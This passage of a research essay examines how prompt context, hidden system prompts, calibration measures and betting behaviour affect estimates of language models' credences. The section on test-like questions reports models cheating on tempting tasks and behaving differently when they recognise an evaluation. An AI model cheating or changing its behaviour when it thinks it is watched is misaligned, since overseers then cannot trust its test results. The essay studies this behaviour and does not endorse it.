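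Another condition introduced the asker as a university researcher studying how language models respond to surveys. This changed the share of Democrat-leaning answers by no more than 5 percentage points in any model, which is what we would expect if the models had already assumed a researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model treats the unnamed asker as a researcher with probability 0.9 and as a conservative voter with probability 0.1. It would say "yes" to the researcher with probability 0.70 and to the voter with probability 0.20. Its probability of "yes" after the unmarked prompt is then an average over the two:

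0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65.

Naming the researcher moves this figure only to 0.70, whereas naming the voter moves it to 0.20. But if the model had a disposition of its own, we would also expect naming the researcher to change little, because a researcher who studies language models gives no sign of disagreeing with the model.

Askers who are neither researchers nor partisans make a better test. Törnberg and Schimmel tried "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student with civics homework, and a retiree with a mailed survey. On average, the ordinary American and the retiree moved answers about 7% as far to the right as the conservative did, and the student hardly moved them. If the models leaned left mainly to suit an academic, the retiree should have weakened the lean more, unless the models treat retirees as wanting the same answers as academics, which the experimenters didn't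 check. So the inferred asker probably explains only a small part of the default lean, though how much varies by model. The ordinary American moved GPT-5's answers 22% as far as the conservative did, and moved DeepSeek-R1's slightly to the left.

People who don't announce a political side get similar answers, which gives some support to the idea of a privileged context. A defender of that idea could say that a range of ordinary contexts shows the model's own view, and that the unmarked prompt is a convenient example from that range. Conservative Republicans are ordinary users too, but excluding them isn't arbitrary, because they tell the model what they think before it answers.

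It doesn't make the default context-free. All these askers were apparently American, and all the questions were multiple choice, which the models had named as the sign of a researcher. If that format pushes answers to the left, it does so for the retiree too, so changing the asker wouldn't reveal the effect. The ordinary American and the retiree also said they were filling in a survey themselves, so the model may have been helping them with their answers instead of giving its own. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that any baseline needs some wording, which may hint at who is asking. They don't claim that the left lean would disappear under a truly neutral prompt.

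### From opinions to facts

These are opinions, not credences in factual claims. "The rich are too highly taxed", a statement in the Political Compass Test, has no agreed truth value, so a model that adapts its answer to the asker isn't necessarily misreporting a credence. Factual questions leave less room for tact, and the asker's identity is rarely evidence about the answer, so we might expect answers to them to vary less with the asker.

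*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) comes closest to a factual version of the experiment. It compares the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to users with different apparent identities, on subjects that included medicine, law and politically charged facts. Older users were more likely to get conservative answers to the political questions and less likely to be told to see a doctor, even with the same symptoms. A user's age is no evidence about a political fact, and although it can be evidence about a patient, old age would normally be a reason for more caution. The two models tended to favour the same groups in medicine and politics but opposite ones in law, so there is no single effect of the asker's identity that a researcher could measure once and subtract.

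But the study records answers, which can change after a small shift in credence or stay the same after a large one. Xu and colleagues did record stated confidence, but they varied who was answering, not who was asking. No experiment seems to have put the same factual claims to a model, varied only the asker, and recorded a probability each time. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, and without it we can't say whether the unnamed asker affects credence.

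### What "no system prompt" contains

Even when a researcher sends only a question, the software may add to it, as Qwen2.5's template does. Llama-3's template adds no system prompt, but later Llama models differ. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. The question follows a system section that contains a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, a current date of 23 July 2024, and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a template for a derivative of Llama 3.2 adds both dates to every prompt without images, even if the user types only a question, and omits them if the user attaches an image.

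Anyone can read the template of an open model, but users of a commercial one have to find out what it receives by other means. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API. The model gave the right date, although nothing in the request mentioned it. Willison then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the right date in French, so a developer's own system prompt doesn't displace the hidden text. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar practice with an older model, GPT-4o mini. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on its developer forum, someone replying on the company's behalf confirmed that it appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff, and explained that the model was more likely to get things wrong about the past year without it.

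A date is useful evidence for some claims. A model that knows today's date can lower its credence that France are still the world champions at football. The date is irrelevant to the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, though irrelevant text can still move a probability. It probably moves this one very little, but nobody outside the company can remove the date to check. The date also changes, so researchers who send the same bare question in different months are using different contexts. When Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-5 with no system prompt, the context may have included a date they didn't write.

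### What developers tell models to assume

By training a model, developers also influence what it assumes about an unknown asker, and those assumptions don't appear in the prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, treats user and developer messages interchangeably unless a conversation contains both, in which case the developer's messages have more authority. A lone question therefore doesn't put the model into a special mode. OpenAI also acknowledges there that a model reached through the API can't determine whether there is a user apart from the developer.

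The same document says models should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". When a message contains no instructions, such as a pasted error message, they should work out what the user wants and give a robust answer or a safe guess. Under this guidance, a model is supposed to imagine an asker even when the prompt doesn't identify one.

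OpenAI's own example shows that the approved answer to a plain factual question can depend on a listener nobody mentioned. A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real and provides no other context. The approved reply is that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. A flat "no" counts as a violation, partly because the user might be a parent with a child listening. The model's credence that the tooth fairy is real is presumably close to 0, but the approved reply neither affirms nor denies it. The Minimal Assent Connection would discard that reply and compute a credence from whatever probability was left on "yes" and "no". Most factual questions, however, give no reason to imagine a child listening.

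OpenAI has since revised the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the update of October 29, 2026. The new text puts more weight on understanding people's intentions when their instructions don't cover a situation. If anything, this gives a model more reason to think about who is asking. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with an earlier version and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

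### Questions that look like tests

A model that assumes a researcher is asking may also conclude that it is being tested. In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to act as if the side effects of their actions were real, even when they were probably in an evaluation, and the rule is also in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version. It is meant for models that send emails or delete files. Stating a probability has hardly any side effects, so the rule gives little guidance on how to answer a question that looks like part of a test.

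*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how recognising a test affects models, comparing six models' behaviour in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the model had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests, although we would expect a model to do better if it was trying to impress an examiner. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved success rates in opposite directions.

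Other models may react to the announcement alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. If the difference between the models is real, researchers can't assume that a prompt that was harmless for one model will be harmless for the next.

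Both studies measured how models act during tasks, not how confident they are in a claim. The best evidence about bare questions is still the descriptions Törnberg and Schimmel collected, in which models nearly always recognised a multiple-choice question as research. If Hsu and Arnesen's result carries over to credences, recognising a test matters less than what the model supposes the test is for. For example, if a researcher asks only how likely it is that a certain bridge opened before 1900, a model that takes this for a test of knowledge might say 95%, while one that takes it for a test of humility might say 60%. The researcher could prevent this guesswork by saying that the answer will be scored for accuracy, but then the prompt would no longer be unmarked.

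## Whether accuracy or behaviour can choose between contexts

Even if a model always guesses why someone is asking, the guess may do little harm as long as equally plain prompts produce about the same number. If they don't, we need another way to choose among them. We could prefer the context whose credences are closest to the truth, or the one whose credences best predict what the model does.

### Whether equally plain prompts agree

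Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed the text before it. They tested five open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on questions from four datasets, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model first gave a short guess and a probability that the guess was correct. They then placed the same guess after several other prompts and each time computed its token confidence, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities.

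They judged the results partly by AUROC, which here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Text before the answer | Token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" ending the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" starting the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question, with "Guess:" starting the reply | 0.229 | 0.611 |
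| Request for a short guess, with "Answer:" starting the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Request for a short guess and a probability, with "Guess:" starting the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The first two prompts differ only in whether "Answer:" comes before or after the turn marker, and their results are nearly the same. The large increase comes with the request for a short guess, which, like the bare question, doesn't mention confidence. Asking for a probability as well had almost no effect on the ranking. When Kim and Kang removed that request from the last prompt, AUROC was 0.759, though average confidence fell to 0.663.

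The choice of prompt can also change which kind of confidence looks better. On average, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is better than token confidence after a bare question but worse than token confidence after a request for a short guess. Between the second and fourth prompts in the table, neither of which asks for confidence, the better measure also clearly switched in 3 of the 20 individual combinations by AUROC and in 4 by calibration. Bigger models seem to be affected too, since four with up to 72 billion parameters shifted at least as much between the first prompt and the last.

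If the bare question reveals the models' own credence, then their average credence in their answers is 0.149. That would make them remarkably underconfident, since the figure was lower than the share of answers they got right in 18 of the 20 combinations. The prompt that produced the answers would make them overconfident instead, with a figure that was too high in all 20.

### Competition between wordings

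Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with belief. A model assigns probability to strings of words, so "Paris" competes with "The capital of France is Paris" as well as with "Lyon". Suppose a model is 90% sure of Paris throughout. After a bare question it gives the name alone in one reply out of six, and after a request for a short guess it does so in nine out of ten. The probability of the string "Paris" is then

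0.90 × 1/6 = 0.15 after the bare question, and

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 after the request for a short guess.

Competition between phrasings can also disturb the ranking, because a model answers some questions in full sentences more often than others. Suppose it is 90% sure that Paris is the capital of France but gives the name alone in only 10% of replies, and is 50% sure which chemist discovered some element but gives the name alone in 40%. Token confidence is then 0.09 for Paris and 0.20 for the chemist, so the less certain answer ranks higher. If a request for brevity raises both shares to 90%, the figures become 0.81 and 0.45, which corrects the order. AUROC would rise even though the model's beliefs had not changed.

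Several of the results Kim and Kang report fit this explanation. They replaced each model's answer with the dataset's reference answer, which often words the same fact differently. In the prompt that produced the answers, a model's correct answers had an average token confidence of 0.833, while the reference answers to the same questions had 0.460. Context also had a much smaller effect when the models picked a lettered option instead of writing an answer. It never changed which measure had the better AUROC, and for four of the five models it changed the difference in calibration between the measures by 0.057 or less. This isn't a clean test, because the plain prompt in that format already asked for only a letter. The calibration difference still changed a lot for Qwen3.5-9B, so competition between wordings may not explain the whole effect.

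The assent ratio avoids part of the problem by discarding everything except assent and dissent, but an open question doesn't have such a short list of replies. Asking models to state their confidence doesn't avoid the problem entirely either. When Kim and Kang supplied two correct forms of the same answer, the models stated 11 percentage points more confidence in the dataset's preferred form than in the first alternative on its list. Their stated confidence differed by only about 6 points on average between a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong one.

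### Robustness to rephrasing

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much confidence in an answer varies when only the instructions change. They tested nine models on factual questions. For stated confidence, they used seven versions of the request, which asked for a "probability", a "certainty" or a "confidence", either as a number on one of several scales or as a phrase such as "Highly Likely". For token confidence, they used ten versions of an instruction to answer the question.

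The standard deviation across versions averaged 0.096 for stated confidence and 0.084 for token confidence, compared with 0.272 for random numbers. It varied widely between models. For stated confidence, it was 0.055 for GPT-4o and 0.249 for OLMo 2 7B, which did hardly better than chance. It also varied widely between questions. GPT-4o's confidence in one answer about a children's TV series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

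Token confidence moved far less here than it did for Kim and Kang, probably because the instructions all pushed for a bare or brief answer, so competition between wordings had less room to vary. A capable model's confidence is therefore usually fairly steady across prompts that ask for the same form of reply. That helps someone who wants to treat small differences in wording as measurement error, but they still need some other basis for choosing which form of reply to ask for.

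### Accuracy as a tie-breaker

We could choose the context in which the model's confidence best tracks the truth. This standard isn't arbitrary in the way that a favourite wording is, because the truth about a claim is the same in every context. It also suits anyone who agrees with Hofweber and colleagues that beliefs aim at truth, since the model's beliefs would best meet that aim in the most accurate context. A researcher can apply the standard easily by scoring each context on claims with known answers and using the most accurate one for other claims.

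The first difficulty is that "best tracks the truth" can mean several things. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was nearly the same after Kim and Kang's bare question (0.309) as in the prompt that produced the answers (0.308). AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was clearly higher in the second. Which prompt was better calibrated also depended on how hard the questions were. The prompt that produced the answers was better calibrated in 8 of the 10 combinations where models got more than half the questions right, but in none where they got fewer than half right.

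Which context looks better calibrated depends on the quiz, because one gives low figures and the other gives high ones. If one always gave 0.15 and the other always gave 0.73, the first would look well calibrated on a quiz where the model scores 20%, and the second on a quiz where it scores 70%. Choosing by calibration would mean taking the model's own credence from the first context on hard subjects and from the second on easy ones.

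The Brier score, a better measure, can break the tie. It is the average squared distance between confidence and the truth, so it penalises both bad calibration and bad ranking. Kim and Kang first rescaled each context's figures to fit how often the answers were right. The bare question then scored 0.196 and the prompt that produced the answers scored 0.170, where lower is better. So accuracy can be used to choose between contexts, at least for these models and questions.

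Keeling and Street relay a deeper objection, that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated speaker. A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows how little calibration requires. They gave 100,000 imaginary questions random difficulties, so that half of all answers were correct on average. An estimator that always gave 0.5 had a calibration error of zero. Another, which used each question's difficulty but ignored the answer it was supposed to judge, had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model could do well on both measures without any view about the particular answer if it had learned which kinds of question people find hard and played a suitably cautious expert.

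A defender can rightly reply that if a model can tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones, its weights must contain information about which answers are right, because sounding like a forecaster wouldn't help it do that. But this shows only that the information is there. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat may still give the expected answers in a geography exam. Those answers are more accurate than their beliefs, so anyone who wants to know their beliefs should ignore the exam. If we define a model's credence by its most accurate context, we rule out by definition the possibility that it has a false belief it can set aside on request.

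Of the five methods Xia and colleagues compared, the one with the best Brier score (0.211, against 0.287 for token confidence and 0.382 for stated confidence) used a small separate model trained to predict, from a question and an answer, whether the answer was right. It was also the least affected by rephrasing. We would therefore choose its figures on either accuracy or stability, yet nobody would call them GPT-4o's credences. Limiting the comparison to GPT-4o's own outputs would exclude them, but the reason for that limit is a view about whose credence we are measuring, which is the question accuracy was supposed to settle.

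The context that gives the most accurate answer may also fail to explain what the model does. Suppose a model decides whether to admit patients with a certain symptom, under a rule that admission is worthwhile if the chance of serious illness exceeds 30%. When told to answer as an epidemiologist, it correctly puts the chance at 10%. When asked without a role, it says 60%, and it admits nearly all of these patients. The admissions make sense only if the model is relying on something closer to 60%.

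### Behaviour as a tie-breaker

That case suggests choosing the credence that predicts the model's decisions, a standard that behaviourists and mentalists can both accept. The main complication is that decisions also depend on preferences. A model that treats a patient might have a credence of 0.30 that the patient is ill and a treatment threshold of 0.25, or a credence of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50.

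Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test a model's beliefs against its decisions without assuming its preferences. They gave GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in cases concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. In one context, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate context, so that this probability could not influence the decision, it read the same description and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

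Their first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used in its decisions. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, 20 of whom have it, and not in the other 60, 10 of whom have it. If the model had based its decisions only on the 30%, both groups should contain about the same share of ill patients. The shares are 50% and 17%, so the model used information that the stated probability left out.

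All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test. To see how much the failures mattered, the experimenters predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the decision as a second predictor and checked how far the squared error fell. The table gives the average reduction for each model and the results of a side experiment, in which they asked for the probability again and said that the answer would be scored by its squared error.

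| Model | Fall in error from adding the decision | Change in stated probability with the scoring note | Variation when repeating the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.218 | 0.097 |

The reductions are small for every model except Llama, and Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models behave almost as if their stated probabilities guided them. The average reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%.

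A model could fail the test even if it talks and acts from the same credence. The last column shows that a stated probability typically moves by about 0.10 when someone asks again. If a single hidden credence produces both the statement and the decision, and each adds its own noise, the decision will contain information that the statement missed. Smolin and Wilder treat their own data this way, and the failures would then result from imprecise measurement.

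The second test is whether decisions shift towards the options that are better if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly shifted the wrong way only for Llama on fever. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests if and only if it behaves like some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated belief. They add that this can't rule out a model that misreports its beliefs skilfully enough to pass.

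They also rescaled the stated probabilities to make them better calibrated, and the decisions still contained extra information in every combination. This is expected, because rescaling can turn every 30% into a 45% but can't separate the two groups of patients who both received 30%. Improving calibration may therefore not improve how well the probabilities fit the decisions.

### Bets against the stated belief

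Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found much larger gaps. They took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured seven models' confidence in each outcome, both as stated by the model and from its token probabilities. They then gave each model $100 and asked it to bet at the odds implied by the site's forecasts.

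The size of the best bet follows from the credence. For a model told to maximise the logarithm of its money, the share to stake on "yes" is

(credence − market probability) / (1 − market probability).

With a credence of 0.554 and a market probability of 0.454, the stake is 0.100 / 0.546 of the $100, or about $18. A credence below 0.454 calls for a bet on "no". Since a model could pick the right side but bet the wrong amount, Pal and colleagues also checked the side alone. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its measured belief favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they could evidently do the arithmetic.

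The two prompts weren't equivalent, though, because the odds appeared only in the request for a bet. Odds are evidence, and a sensible forecaster would move towards them. But that adjustment can't easily explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that starts at 0.30, is shown a market probability of 0.454 and moves up to 0.40 should still bet on "no", but should bet less.

Two other differences may matter more. The experimenters told the model to form its own estimate before betting and let it reason, whereas the token measure allowed only a single letter, T or F. If Wagner and Abend are right about what training does to such answers, a model with a credence of 0.60 might put 0.98 on T. At a market probability of 0.75 it should bet on "no", but the experimenters would count that bet as contradicting the 0.98. This doesn't explain the mismatches that also appeared between bets and stated confidence.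 In those cases, the model may have reached a different estimate the second time.

Pal and colleagues report that models with better-calibrated token confidence tended to bet less in line with it, with a rank correlation of −0.46 under one betting goal and −0.25 under the other. This is weak evidence that accuracy and behaviour favour different credences, because there were only seven models, the correlations for stated confidence were slightly positive, and the comparison is between models, not between contexts for the same model.

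### Whether actions also vary with context

We can use a model's behaviour to choose between contexts only if that behaviour varies less across contexts than the model's statements do. The sides the models chose under the two betting goals did agree, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90. But both prompts contained the same odds and much the same instructions, so we would expect roughly this much agreement even if the credence behind the bets were specific to the betting context.

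Other actions change with small differences in wording. Pal and colleagues also challenged models' answers and recorded whether they kept them. Mistral Small kept a correct answer 51% of the time when the user asked it to reconsider, and 73% when asked whether it was sure, though neither challenge contains more evidence of a mistake than the other. (Llama 3.1 8B varied less, at 41% to 46% across five challenges.) The correlation between Llama's confidence, measured by repeated answers, and its tendency to keep an answer also depended on the prompt. It rose from 0.59 to 0.75 when the system prompt told the model to stick to beliefs it was confident in. Behaviour in longer tasks varies too, as with the model that cheated less when a line of text identified the task as part of a benchmark.

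The speaker in Jessica's dialogue expects this, saying that a prompt about a specific decision gives a model a different probability distribution. If so, anyone asking which credence explains the model's decisions must also specify which decisions. We would end up with one credence for each setting, much as philosophers who assign credences to threads would predict. Kim and Kang say that no context is a neutral baseline for token confidence, and they advise measuring it in the prompt where it will be used. A hospital that wants to know when its triage system is unsure should follow that advice, whatever its view of the model's own beliefs.

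However, a change in action needn't mean a change in credence. Mistral might be equally sure of its answer after both challenges but more willing to give way after one. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to offer bets at many prices in each context. Take the model that states 0.90 in Hindi and 0.40 in a coding session for the claim that the town library opened in 1987. The researcher could offer it a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If the model will pay up to 90 cents in Hindi and up to 40 cents in the coding session, it has a different credence in each setting, which governs both what it says and what it does. If it will pay up to 90 cents in both, the 0.40 affected only what the model said, and its behaviour favours the Hindi answer. If it will pay up to 65 cents in both, its behaviour favours a single credence of 0.65, which it stated in neither setting.

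The published results somewhat favour the view that strong models have a single credence, but only within a narrow range of contexts. For three of the four models that Yamin and colleagues tested, the scoring note changed stated probabilities about as much as repeating the question did. Smolin and Wilder could also predict many kinds of response from one number. But the prompts in these studies all described the same case in much the same way, and none gave the model a character to play or came after a long conversation. Personas, earlier turns and the language of the question can change a model's answers far more, and none of these studies offered the model bets in those conditions. We therefore can't tell from them whether a model that denies the Earth's motion while playing Aristotle would also bet that the Earth doesn't move.
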